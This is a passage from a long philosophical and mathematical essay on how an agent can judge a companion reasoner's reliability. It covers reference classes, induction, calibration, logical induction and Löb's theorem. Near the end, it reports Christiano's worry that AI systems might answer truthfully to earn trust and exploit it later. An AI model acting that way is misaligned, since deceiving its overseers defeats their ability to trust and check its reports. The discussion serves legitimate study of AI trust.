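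Any such rule also has to exclude artificial classes. For example, the agent could form a class containing only the new question and the one verdict that an audit found wrong. This class is narrower than the class of long counting problems, and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Kyburg, who discovered the difficulty, and Pollock both restricted which classes may be used, in ways that exclude many classes of the form "either this or that". Bacchus and colleagues reply that some of these classes are useful. In their example, a doctor who knows only that a genetic disease affects 2% of babies in two populations combined would have to ignore that figure under such restrictions. Thorn instead considers how the agent arrives at the statistic. The agent can work out the artificial class's accuracy only by treating the new question separately from the audited verdict, and by then already knows of a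 relevant difference between them.

### Pooling the record across classes

An agent does not have to choose between the three audits and the other 57. It can use the 57 to form an expectation about long counting problems and then let the three revise it. All 57 were correct, so Laplace's rule gives 58/59, or about 98%. If the agent treats this expectation as worth k audits of long counting problems, its estimate becomes

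$$\frac{2 + \tfrac{58}{59}k}{3 + k}$$

The formula gives 79% when k is 2, 91% when k is 10, and 97% when k is 50. Laplace's rule, applied to the three audits alone, is the same formula with k set to 2 and an initial expectation of one half.

The number k measures how similar the agent expects accuracy to be across classes of question, so it should be large if accuracy hardly varies between them. With plenty of data, statisticians can estimate k from how much the classes' records differ, but the agent has only one mistake to go on. Suppose the average accuracy is 98% and the audits fall into three classes: short questions, long counting problems and other long computations. The record is only about 1.6 times as probable with a k of 10 as it would be if all three classes had the same accuracy, and about 1.3 times as probable as with a k of 2. So the agent has to choose k using other knowledge,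 such as how much accuracy varies for similar reasoners or whether long counts give the pair's methods more chances to go wrong.

Bacchus and colleagues avoid choosing classes by treating every possible state of the world that fits the agent's knowledge as equally probable. They show that this automatically favors more specific information where it should and combines competing figures. But their work mainly concerns drawing conclusions about an individual from known statistics, and here the agent has to estimate the statistics from a small sample.

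Another approach is to use the data to choose the classes. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, written for courts weighing statistical evidence, adapts statistical methods for choosing between models. A common method picks the division of the data that makes the results most probable, after a penalty for each extra rate it has to estimate. Estimating a separate accuracy for long counting problems makes the agent's record about 24 times as probable, and one standard penalty divides that by only 2.7, so the method would put those problems in their own class. But it would just as readily separate any three audits that included the mistake, such as the three that the agent happened to run on a Tuesday. The method is therefore useful only if the agent has some prior reason to take the candidate classes seriously.

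### Predictions that fit many classes at once

Computer scientists have developed a way to calibrate a model on many classes of question at once, so you don't have to pick one. Suppose a model assigns each question a probability that the agreed verdict is correct. For each class, you compare the average of these probabilities with the proportion of verdicts that audits find correct. If they differ by more than a tolerance ε, you shift the model's predictions for that class. With enough data, each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends with the two figures within ε of each other for every class. This property is called *multicalibration*.

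Two models can both have it and still disagree about individual questions, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out. The remedy is to treat the disagreement itself as a new class:

1. Collect the questions on which the two models differ by more than ε.
2. Divide them according to which model gives the higher probability, and keep the larger group.
3. On that group the two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one must be more than ε/2 away from the truth.
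4. Use data from the group to find out which, correct it and start again.

Each round improves at least one model, so the models eventually agree about nearly everything. For example, at most about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases.

Our agent has only 60 audits, but it can still use the method to find which problems to audit next. Suppose one model gives every agreed verdict a 0.97 probability of being correct, while another gives 0.60 for long counting problems and nearly 1 for the rest. The models differ by 0.37 on long counting problems, so at least one of them is off by 0.185 or more. The existing audits can't settle which, because a pair with 97% accuracy would still make at least one mistake in three such problems about 9% of the time. Ten more audits of randomly chosen long counting problems probably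 could. At least nine of the ten verdicts would be correct about 97% of the time if the accuracy were 0.97, but only about 5% of the time if it were 0.60. If seven or eight were correct, the agent would have reason to doubt both figures.

This makes the problem smaller for someone who makes many predictions, but it doesn't tell the agent what to believe about a single question when it has no more data. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a related difficulty for the claim that calibration within groups makes equal risk scores mean the same thing for everyone. To know that it does, you must already know which groups are right for the individuals concerned. But if you had a general way to find the right group for each person, you could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need calibration to protect you. The agent still has to judge similarity when it chooses which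 classes to put on the list.

### Classes the agent can recognize and questions it can check

A reasoner with limited resources can use a class of questions only if it can tell whether a new question belongs to the class without first answering the question. Wesley Salmon recommended using the broadest class that is *homogeneous*, meaning that dividing it further would not change the rate. If the agent and companion each give the same answer whenever they are asked the same question, the only homogeneous classes are those in which their agreed verdicts are all right or all wrong, since any mixed class can be divided further. The agent would have to know the answer already to place a new question in one of these classes.

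So the agent needs classes it can recognize with little computation. Anyone can see that 2^67 − 1 has the form 2^p − 1, but it took Cole a long search to discover that it belongs to the class of numbers with a nine-digit factor. The length of a question, its subject, the method used and whether the agent ran out of time are all easy to observe. Multicalibration suits a limited reasoner because it requires accuracy only on a chosen list of classes, which can be restricted to those the reasoner can identify. More computing power can change which class the agent should use, even if nothing new happens in the outside world. For example, a quick check may reveal that a long counting problem has a symmetry that reduces it to a short one.

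The second difficulty is that the agent could audit only the questions it had the resources to settle. It wants the companion's help on questions that take too much work to settle, and those are the least likely to appear in its record. The three audited long counting problems may have been the shortest of their kind. Mersenne faced this problem too, since people of his time could check his rule only on small exponents.

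If the long questions had a known chance of selection, the agent could weight its audits as described earlier. Suppose 64 of the 164 agreed verdicts concerned short questions and 100 concerned long ones. The agent audited 48 of the short ones, all correct, and 12 of the long ones, 11 of them correct. If each set of audits was a random sample of its kind, the weighted accuracy is

$$\frac{64 \times 1 + 100 \times \tfrac{11}{12}}{164} \approx 0.95$$

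instead of 0.98. But if the agent can't audit anything that takes more than a day, questions above that limit have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for their absence. Without further assumptions, the 60 audits show only that between 59 and 163 of the 164 agreed verdicts are correct, or between 36% and 99%.

Selection can also make a reasoner look less reliable than it is. An agent that audits verdicts when they seem suspicious will find mistakes more often than if it chose verdicts at random. It should therefore record why it chose each question, as well as the result.

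### Holding the question fixed or letting it vary

The choice of class also affects whether the agent can treat the two reasoners as independent. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) shows this for Condorcet's 1785 theorem about voting. In that theorem, voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly and their votes are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

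Within a single trial, jurors' votes can be independent once the evidence and their other shared influences are held fixed, as explained earlier. But nobody can say whether these jurors are more likely than not to be right, because the evidence may be misleading. For example, an innocent defendant may have confessed to protect the real murderer. An observer who sees that the evidence strongly suggests guilt can infer that most jurors will probably vote to convict. Their chance of being right is then high if the defendant is guilty and low if the defendant is innocent, and the observer doesn't know which is true.

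Suppose the trial is drawn at random from a large class of trials. It is reasonable to think that jurors are right in most of them, since misleading cases are the exception. If jurors were usually wrong, someone who noticed could do better by reversing all their verdicts. But the shared influences now vary from trial to trial, so the votes are no longer independent. If 99 of the first 100 voters are wrong, the next one probably is too. Dietrich concludes that we cannot justify assuming both that jurors are usually right and that their votes are independent.

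The formula for agreement between two reasoners has the same two requirements. If the agent and companion are deterministic programs, each is either certain to be right about the 60-step paths or certain to be wrong, and the agent can't tell which. Their errors are then trivially independent, but no record can supply the p and q that the formula needs. The agent can estimate p and q from a class of questions, but some questions in the class will be harder for both reasoners, so their errors will tend to coincide. Auditing the verdicts they agree on removes the need for independence, but the proportion found correct still describes a class of questions. Dietrich notes that a person can be more competent in one class of problems than in another, and that one can always invent a class in which they are as incompetent as one likes by including only problems they get wrong.

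Theories of knowledge and justification have a version of this problem. *Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source or process. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor states reliabilism's central idea this way: a justified belief tends to be true across some domain of relevantly similar situations. Reliabilists disagree about whether those are the situations most like the actual one or the situations in which conditions are normal. The *generality problem* is that any particular belief results from many types of process at once, and these can differ in reliability. For example, the agent formed its belief by agreeing with the companion, by agreeing with it on a long computation, and by agreeing with it on a long counting problem.

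Mathematical beliefs make this problem harder to avoid. If we asked only whether the same belief would be true in similar situations, a lucky guess that 2^67 − 1 is composite would count as perfectly reliable, because the number is composite in every possible situation. To distinguish the guess from Lucas's proof, we have to ask how well each method does on other questions, and then we must say which questions count. A reliabilist could hold that there is a correct class of questions even if nobody can identify it. That might settle whether the agent's belief is justified, but it wouldn't help the agent decide how confident to be.

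When the candidate classes seem equally good, the evidence may not determine whom to trust. Suppose you are 80% confident that a colleague does good work, and then someone who has just lost an award to him tells you his work is sloppy. If you judge her by her past statements to you, you might consider her 80% reliable, and your confidence in him should fall to 50%. If you judge her by what people tend to say about rivals who have beaten them, you might consider her 30% reliable, and your confidence in him should rise to about 90%. Some philosophers would conclude that either response is rational, and that you may choose between them on practical grounds, such as the value of an existing friendship or the harm misplaced trust could do. Averaging the two figures would not obviously help, because the evidence might not determine how much weight to give each.

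The agent has less freedom than this. Its three classes are nested, so their evidence overlaps, and its main remaining choice is k. Any k from 2 to 50 gives an estimate between 79% and 97%, and auditing more long counting problems would narrow that range. When a mistake would be more serious, the agent has good reason to require more confidence before acting, but this doesn't seem to be a reason to change its estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

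### Whether every interpretation of probability has the problem

Hájek's claim covers important versions of every major interpretation of probability, and is clearest for frequencies. If a probability is a proportion within a class, a single question has no probability until someone names the class. The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equally probable cases, so the probability depends on how one divides them. The propensity interpretation treats probabilities as tendencies of a physical arrangement to produce certain results, so the probability depends on how one describes the arrangement.

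The claim is more controversial for people who define probabilities as degrees of belief. They can say that the agent should take all its evidence into account, so there is no reference class to choose. Hájek replies that such theories escape the problem by constraining belief too little to be a useful guide. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that changing the interpretation of probability doesn't solve the problem, and says the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief.

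The agent's example supports this reply. An agent that conditions on all 60 audits never has to name a class, but it must have an opinion about how much accuracy varies between kinds of question. Two agents with the same evidence and coherent beliefs could choose a k of 2 and a k of 50, and end up 18 percentage points apart. The agent therefore has to choose starting beliefs instead of a class. That problem is easier to handle, because starting beliefs can come in degrees and data can correct them.

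Hájek also separates the question of what a probability is from the question of which one to use. The first has a simple answer if probabilities are always conditional on something. The verdict then has one probability of being correct given that it concerns a long computation and another given that it concerns a long counting problem, and these are not estimates of some single underlying probability. This view suits arithmetic well because, given the axioms and the two verdicts, the probability that the agreed answer is correct is 0 or 1, and an agent that can't calculate which has to condition on less. Hájek concedes that the second question, which conditional probability should guide us, remains open.

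Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, suggests a practical way to decide which questions count as similar. In this view, every probability depends on a choice about which features to consider. Even the 1 in 6 for a die ignores exactly how the die leaves the hand. Probabilities are useful when they are calibrated on the right set of events, meaning that they add up to the number of those events that happen. If they are calibrated on each set of outcomes that matter equally to the agent, the total benefit the agent expects from a series of decisions equals the total it will get.

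The right set of future questions depends on which decisions the agent will make. Suppose the agent and its companion will agree on 100 future verdicts. Five concern long counting problems and are 60% accurate, while the other 95 are 99% accurate. About 97 will be correct, so a confidence of 0.97 in each is calibrated on the whole set. If all 100 verdicts matter equally and the agent acts on every one, 0.97 is the right estimate of how often it will be right. But if it can settle the other 95 by itself and relies on the companion only for the long counting problems, it will expect about five correct answers and get three.

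## Uniformity principles and the step to new questions

After settling on a class of similar questions, the agent still needs a reason to extend its audit results to a question it hasn't audited, because the 59 correct answers don't logically imply that a 60th will be correct.

Bread has nourished us in the past, and we expect the next loaf to do the same. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked what reasoning takes us from the first claim to the second, when the next loaf "may be only in appearance similar". The step seems to need a *uniformity principle*, an assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones in some stated respect.

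In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson sets out Hume's dilemma for anyone who argues for a uniformity principle. A demonstration, like a proof in geometry, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. We can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change, so no demonstration can establish the principle. An argument from experience is circular because it already assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

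The first half of the dilemma works differently for our agent. Hume held that arithmetic allows demonstration. If the companion is a fixed program, whether it answers a particular sum correctly is a mathematical fact that a long enough computation would demonstrate, but the agent lacks the resources to run that computation. The second half applies unchanged. Even if the agent has often extended its record to new questions and later audits proved it right, those questions are now old, and relying on that success for the next question extends a record again.

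Henderson notes that the first half of Hume's argument does not rule out a demonstration that the next loaf will *probably* nourish us. Laplace's rule, which gave the agent a probability of 60/62, can look like such a demonstration.

### Exchangeability and the new question

Laplace's rule depends on a judgment that Bruno de Finetti called *exchangeability*, that the order of the cases makes no difference to their probability. For the agent, "correct, correct, wrong" must be exactly as probable as "wrong, correct, correct", and the same must hold for longer series. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an unlimited series to be exchangeable has the same probabilities as someone who believes in an unknown accuracy θ and treats the verdicts as independent given θ. The probability of a particular series of n verdicts, k of them correct, is then

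$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k} f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where f describes how plausible the agent found each accuracy at the start. If f is flat, the probability that the next verdict is correct comes to (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule.

An attraction of this result is that the agent doesn't have to believe that nature is uniform or that a hidden accuracy really exists. It only has to regard the cases as interchangeable. But the new question has to be one of those cases. Suppose that before any audits, a reliable informant had told the agent that exactly two of the 61 verdicts were wrong. Exchangeability would require the agent to give the new verdict a 2/61 chance of being one of them, the same as every other verdict. An agent that can't audit the new question because it is far longer than the rest has good reason to disagree. (Choosing audits at random can replace the assumption,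 but only for questions the agent could have audited.)

The agent could make the weaker judgment that short questions are exchangeable with one another and long ones with one another. But this doesn't settle how much its record on short questions should count when it faces a long one, so the agent must again decide how to pool its record across classes.

### A companion that fails beyond a certain length

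Nelson Goodman showed that "unexamined cases resemble examined ones" is empty until someone says in what respect. Call an emerald *grue* if it is examined before some future time T and is green, or is not examined before T and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Emeralds first examined after T could therefore resemble these by being green or by being grue, and in the second case they would be blue.

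A companion can present the same difficulty. Suppose the longest question the agent has audited took 1,024 steps of computation and the new one takes 4,096. On one hypothesis, the shared verdicts are 97% accurate at every length. On another, they are 97% accurate up to 2,000 steps and 3% accurate beyond that. Both make the agent's record equally probable, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them where they started. An agent that was 90% confident of the first hypothesis will remain so after 60 audits or 60 million, if none of them exceeds 2,000 steps. Its confidence in the new verdict should be

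$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.03 \approx 0.88$$

and only an audit of a longer question, or some knowledge of how the two reasoners work, can change the 0.9.

A pattern that holds in every case checked so far can fail in later ones. A program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, one of them for the sign, typically adds correctly until the total passes 2,147,483,647, then returns a negative number. In mathematics, the logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below x, overestimates the count for every x up to at least 10^19. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it eventually underestimates the count. This first happens somewhere below 1.4 × 10^316.

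We can't dismiss the second hypothesis as more complicated just because it mentions a threshold. Goodman argued that whether a hypothesis has to mention a threshold depends on the vocabulary used to state it. People who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the opposite case, would have to mention T to define "green". Simplicity is no safer a guide with programs. The 32-bit program has a threshold without any code to create one, and a programmer who wants correct sums at every length has to write more code.

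The agent might instead try to estimate from its record how often breaks occur as questions get longer. After n successes and no failures, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for m more successes in a row. Going from 1 step to 1,024 takes ten doublings, and the companion has come through all of them without a break. The probability that it comes through two more, to 4,096 steps, is then 11/13, or about 85%. But if the agent counts single steps instead of doublings, the companion has come through 1,024 and has 3,072 to go, and the same rule gives 1,025/4,097, or about 25%. The agent now assumes uniformity over lengths instead of questions, and still has to decide which differences in length count as equal.

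Mathematicians can only ever check comparatively small numbers, so they face this problem too. The philosopher Alan Baker once argued that checking cases therefore gives no support to a general claim about numbers, but his *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* takes the opposite view. The sample is biased, but small numbers are usually a more severe test, because special properties and boundary cases are more common among them. For the agent, short questions are likewise a good way to catch a companion that mishandles special cases, as the programmers did when they forgot about the 180-degree angle, but a poor way to catch one that runs out of memory.

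### Local facts in place of a general principle

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, denies that any universal principle could justify the step to new cases. Chemists infer from some samples of the element bismuth melting at 271°C that all samples do, but they would be foolish to infer from some samples of wax melting at 91°C that all samples of wax do. The two inferences have the same form. The difference comes from the chemistry, since samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

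In Norton's view, facts like this one, which hold only in a particular field, license all good inductions. The world is uniform in only a few respects. A uniformity principle is too vague to use unless it names them, and then it is no longer universal.

Several facts about a companion could together justify the agent in extending its 97% from 1,024 steps to 4,096. The two reasoners might use the same methods at both lengths, have enough time and memory to finish, and store numbers in a form that can't overflow. Their mistakes might also come from something unrelated to length, such as misreading the question.

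Other facts would justify a different figure. Suppose a companion's mistakes are slips that are equally likely at every step, and any slip makes the answer wrong. If it is right on 98% of 100-step questions, it will be right on only 0.98^40, or about 45%, of 4,000-step questions. An agent that knows this can predict the decline without checking the companion's answer to any long question.

These facts also have exceptions. Norton writes that elements are "generally" uniform because some, such as sulfur, have several forms with different melting points. Similarly, many programs multiply short numbers by one method and long numbers by another, so knowing that the companion is the same program as before is less reassuring than it sounds.

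Norton argues that this account escapes Hume's problem. We learned that elements are uniform through other inductions. Further facts licensed those inductions, and we learned those facts by induction too, and so on. Norton concedes that it is unclear where the chain ends, but nobody has shown that it is infinite or that its end poses a problem. This won't satisfy a determined skeptic, but it is more useful to an agent that already trusts much of what it knows about computers and is deciding whether to trust this companion on this question.

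A more practical difficulty is that, for Norton, the licensing facts justify an induction even if the person making it is unaware of them. That may be a good account of which inductions are sound, but an agent deciding how confident to be can use only the facts it has reason to believe. Still, under Norton's approach the agent can look for specific facts, such as how many bits a program uses, instead of trying to establish that the future resembles the past, which it can't investigate. Finding such facts will often take much less work than an audit.

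### The pseudo-random coin

An agent that can't find out how the companion works may hope to discover a pattern in the companion's mistakes. Which patterns the agent can discover depends on which ones it considered possible to begin with. For example, Gaifman describes a pseudo-random coin whose results look random but come from a fixed rule that a program could follow.

Suppose coin tosses follow a very simple rule, alternating between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses, a reasoner who treats them as exchangeable and uses Laplace's rule will give heads a probability of 501/1,002, or one half, and will do the same after a million. Exchangeability makes the reasoner ignore the order of the tosses, and the reasoner began by giving "the tosses alternate forever" a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it.

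The reasoner can fix this by giving the pattern some probability at the start. Suppose it gives alternation one chance in a million and otherwise thinks the coin is fair. Each toss that fits doubles the odds on alternation, so they are about even after 20 tosses and more than 1,000 to 1 after 30. An agent could learn that its companion errs on every seventh question in the same way.

But each pattern that the reasoner allows for adds to its work, because it has to calculate what the pattern predicts. There are about a million possible programs 20 bits long and about a trillion 40 bits long, and some run for a very long time. No reasoner that is a program can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts coin tosses, someone could build a coin that runs the same program and then lands on whichever side has the lower predicted probability (or heads, if they are equal). The coin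 follows a rule that takes barely more computation than the prediction, yet the predictor never gives the actual result a probability above one half. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

### What logical induction guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues focus on patterns that a reasoner could detect with a reasonable amount of computation. They treat each mathematical statement as a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and a reasoner's probability for it as the price at which anyone may buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by trading at the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader has limited computing power if the time it spends choosing its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

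Suppose an efficient program produces an endless series of provable statements, one a day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability a logical inductor gives to the nth statement on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If that probability kept falling below 0.99, a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than 99 cents, wait for the proof and collect a dollar. The trader's profits would then grow without limit, which cannot happen with a logical inductor.

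Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between G. H. Hardy, a mathematician who insisted on proof, and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often worked without it. Once Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he could trust later ones whose proofs were far beyond him.

A second result covers companions that are right only some of the time. Suppose a companion is right on a proportion p of questions in the long run, and no efficient method can pick out an infinite subset on which the proportion is different. The inductor's probability for each new verdict then approaches p. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7. This resembles Salmon's advice to use a homogeneous class, except that here it is enough that no efficient method can divide the class.

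Neither result requires the reasoner to assume beforehand that the companion is reliable. But both concern endless series, and they set no limit on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if somebody changes its probabilities on any finite number of days. So if the agent's new question comes up on day 61, a logical inductor could give the shared verdict a probability of 0, 0.97 or 1 without violating any of the theorems. A particular algorithm will produce a particular number that day, but the theorems give no reason to prefer that number to another algorithm's. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

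The long-run guarantees also depend on feedback. A logical inductor's average error on a series of questions is guaranteed to shrink to zero if it learns the outcome of each prediction before making the next. Without that feedback, even sensible probabilities can have a very poor record. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each batch is entirely true or entirely false depending on a single unpredictable digit of π. A good reasoner gives each statement a 50% probability. But each batch is so much larger than all the earlier ones combined that, by its end, most of the statements so far have turned out the same way. If one hidden flaw affects every long question, the agent's verdicts on those questions are a batch of this kind, and the agent gets no feedback on the verdicts it can't audit.

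### Independence as a default

It is sometimes possible to estimate an answer without any record. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B and know nothing about how the two are related, presume that

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A) \times P(B)$$

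and revise this if you later notice a connection. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule then implies that there are about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. Further considerations raise this by about 30%, mainly because x + 2 is sure to be odd if x is an odd prime.

The same reasoning gives the same first estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, and wrongly implies that there are infinitely many. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use this case to distinguish two sorts of uncertainty. The estimate allows for chance, such as an interval that happens to contain unusually few pairs, but not for the possibility that a new argument will overturn it. The rule can therefore give a probability of 1 to something false.

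The number 2^67 − 1 illustrates such revisions. Its size alone gave the earlier base rate of 1 in 46 that it is prime. But any prime that divides it must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, so no prime below 269 can divide it. Only about one number in ten has no prime factor below 269, so the estimate rises about tenfold, to roughly 1 in 5. Lucas's proof then reduces it to zero. Each estimate was reasonable for someone who did not yet know the next argument.

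Applying the presumption of independence to errors gives Boole's formula, for new questions as well as old ones. But the presumption is a default only for an agent that knows of no connection between the two reasoners' errors. Eckhardt and Lee's proof and Knight and Leveson's observations have already overturned it, and some positive correlation is a better default.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes any set of arguments of this sort and returns a best estimate. They list six properties it should have, and in 2022 they knew of no program with all six. They also did not expect every valid new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth.

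### From trust in oneself to trust in similar minds

Richard Foley's *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) offers a reason to trust people whose record you don't know. You can't show that your own memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, but it is still reasonable to trust them. Other people have broadly similar faculties and surroundings, and you got many of your opinions from them. If you trust yourself but give them no credit, you are inconsistent. So a stranger's belief gives you some reason to believe the same thing.

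One objection is that you have to trust your own reasoning, even to decide whether to trust anyone else. If that necessity is what permits you to trust yourself, the permission may not extend to trusting other people. Foley has a fair reply, which is that you can't do without other people either if they supplied most of what you believe. The argument still doesn't give a number for how much confidence is justified. It also gives an agent that ran out of time little reason to trust a similar companion that had no more time, since the agent's reason to doubt its own answer applies equally to the companion's.

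Similarity also makes shared errors more likely, which is a more serious problem for our purposes. As the two minds become more alike, Foley's argument gives the agent more reason to trust the companion, but the companion's agreement is likely to add less support.

Foley also holds that you lose your reason to trust someone if you already have a conflicting opinion, unless you have grounds to think the other person is better placed. An agent that followed this rule on every question would count the companion's agreements and set aside its disagreements. Consulting the companion could then only raise the agent's confidence, the same problem as in the case of Roxanne and her fuel gauge.

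### An intuition tested on provable claims

Paul Christiano has discussed whether a mathematician in Hardy's position should also trust Ramanujan's intuition on claims that the mathematician can't check.

The mathematician should compare the hypothesis that the intuition produces true claims with the hypothesis that it does so only where the mathematician can check them. No number of checked successes will change the odds between the two, as with the companion that fails beyond a certain length. Christiano answers that the mathematician may extend the trust to claims that can't be checked if the first hypothesis was more probable to begin with. But odds of only 51 to 49 would justify little confidence, especially in a conclusion that needs several such sources to be right.

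The first hypothesis should usually start out much more probable than the second. What a particular mathematician can check depends on that person's skill, time and equipment, and it would be a strange coincidence if the intuition failed exactly where the ability to check ends. The second hypothesis becomes plausible only when something connects the limit of what the mathematician can check to the failure of the intuition.

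A reasoner may be less reliable on claims we cannot check without any intent to deceive, because claims that are hard to check are often also hard to guess. For example, the real Ramanujan told Hardy that his formula for counting primes was generally exact or off by a small number, however far one counted. The formula is very accurate over the range that people could check, but Littlewood's work implies that its error grows without limit.

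The connection may also be deliberate, as when a swindler repays several small loans to get a large one. Christiano worries that AI systems might give true answers to earn trust and exploit it later. He regards this as the hard case, because one cannot tell from the answers alone what is going on inside the system.

It helps to know why a source has been right. Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), considers a program found by searching for one that correctly answers a set of past questions. If the program is complicated, the bare hypothesis that it makes good predictions starts with a low probability, so a careful reasoner will look for a more probable explanation of its success. If the program turns out to make short deductions from a few axioms, its successes are evidence for the axioms, and the reasoner can follow the deductions to kinds of questions that nobody has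 checked. The reasoner can't do this with a method that works for no reason anyone can find, and Christiano worries more about those methods. He would trust the theorems of an automated mathematician whose proofs all have to pass a proof checker, mainly because of how it works rather than its record.

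## What can be proved or tested about a companion

An agent that could prove its companion never makes a mistake would not need a uniformity principle, because it would not matter how the new question compared with the old ones. Such a proof is sometimes possible when the companion is simpler than the agent. When the two reason in the same way, a 1955 theorem by Martin Löb generally rules it out.

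### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent and the companion both accept a claim only after proving it in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If the agent could prove that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, it could accept any theorem the companion announced. To do this, it would have to prove the sentence "if A is provable, then A" for every claim A. Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove this sentence only when it can also prove A. So the agent can get this assurance only for claims it could already prove without the companion.

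Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the derivation. It uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then A". (Kurt Gödel had shown how to write self-referential sentences in arithmetic.) Suppose the system proves "if A is provable, then A". The argument then goes like this:

1. If L is provable, the system also proves "if L is provable, then A", because that is what L means.
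2. If L is provable, the system can prove that it is, since checking a proof is a routine calculation.
3. From these two results the system can derive A. So if L is provable, A is provable.
4. By the starting assumption, if A is provable, then A. So if L is provable, then A. This is L itself, and the system has now proved it.
5. Since L is provable, the system can prove that it is, and A follows.

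None of these steps relies on A being true. If the system could prove "if it is provable that 2^67 − 1 is prime, then 2^67 − 1 is prime", it could prove that the number is prime. It can also prove that the number is composite, so it would be inconsistent.

Ahrenbach applies the same reasoning to the beliefs of ideal reasoners who believe everything that follows from their beliefs, are aware of what they believe and can think about self-referential sentences. If they also believe that they never believe a contradiction, they end up believing one. This result doesn't apply to real people, because they aren't logically omniscient. But on this standard picture, perfect rationality can't include a general belief in one's own consistency.

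*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that is allowed to take a certain action only after verifying a claim A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can establish that A is provable, but it can't infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed. The same problem can arise in the machine's own reasoning if it finds a short proof that A is provable but any proof of A itself would be astronomically long.

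A stronger system can prove that a weaker one's theorems are true. Set theory, for example, does this for Peano arithmetic, so an agent that reasons in set theory can accept what a companion proves in Peano arithmetic. The companion can't prove in Peano arithmetic that the theorems of set theory are true.

### The infinite chain of thesis advisors

Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) uses a story to show why the machine's caution makes sense, even though it looks pedantic. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem. Her only proof is that she heard it from her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does and never states a theorem without a proof. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, who heard it from his, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has carefully checked that the previous person follows the same standards, but nobody has ever proved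 the theorem.

This can't happen if people can trust only those who use a weaker system than their own. Fallenstein expected, but did not formally prove, that the systems could not keep getting weaker forever, so the chain would have to end with someone who had proved the theorem directly. But two people with equally strong systems still can't trust each other.

Weaver suggested a way to keep the chain finite without weakening anyone's system. The machine may act if it has proved that an action is safe, or that this is provable, or that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. A companion that announces a theorem must then report how many layers of "it is provable that" are involved. If it learned the theorem from another prover that reported 1,584 layers, it must report at least 1,585. The number falls by at least one with each step back along the chain, so you reach the original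 prover after at most 1,585 steps.

Weaver points out that counting layers is not always enough. The machine might prove that A is either true or provable without being able to prove either one, and then no particular number of layers applies. Weaver's fuller proposal adds the term "assertible" to the system. The machine may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and this avoids Löb's theorem because "assertible" and "true" are not equivalent in the system. The machine's designers then add a rule that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too.

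This rule is safe only if the original axioms are true, not merely consistent. Suppose the designers took Peano arithmetic and added the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the resulting system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But a machine using it could prove that "0 = 1" is assertible, and would act on that conclusion. So the designers must already trust the axioms, for reasons that the machine can't prove.

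Readers of Fallenstein's story objected that real provers always have some chance of error, so a real reasoner would base its trust in them on a probability instead of a proof. One reply was that nobody yet understood probabilistic reasoning about logical claims well, and that the problem might or might not remain if probabilities replaced proofs.

The objection seems right about the thesis advisors. Suppose each person passes on a yes/no verdict correctly 99% of the time and otherwise reverses it. Even if the first of them proved the theorem, after 100 steps the final report is only about 57% likely to match the original verdict. This probability falls toward 50% as the chain gets longer, so an infinite chain gives no evidence about whether the theorem is true.

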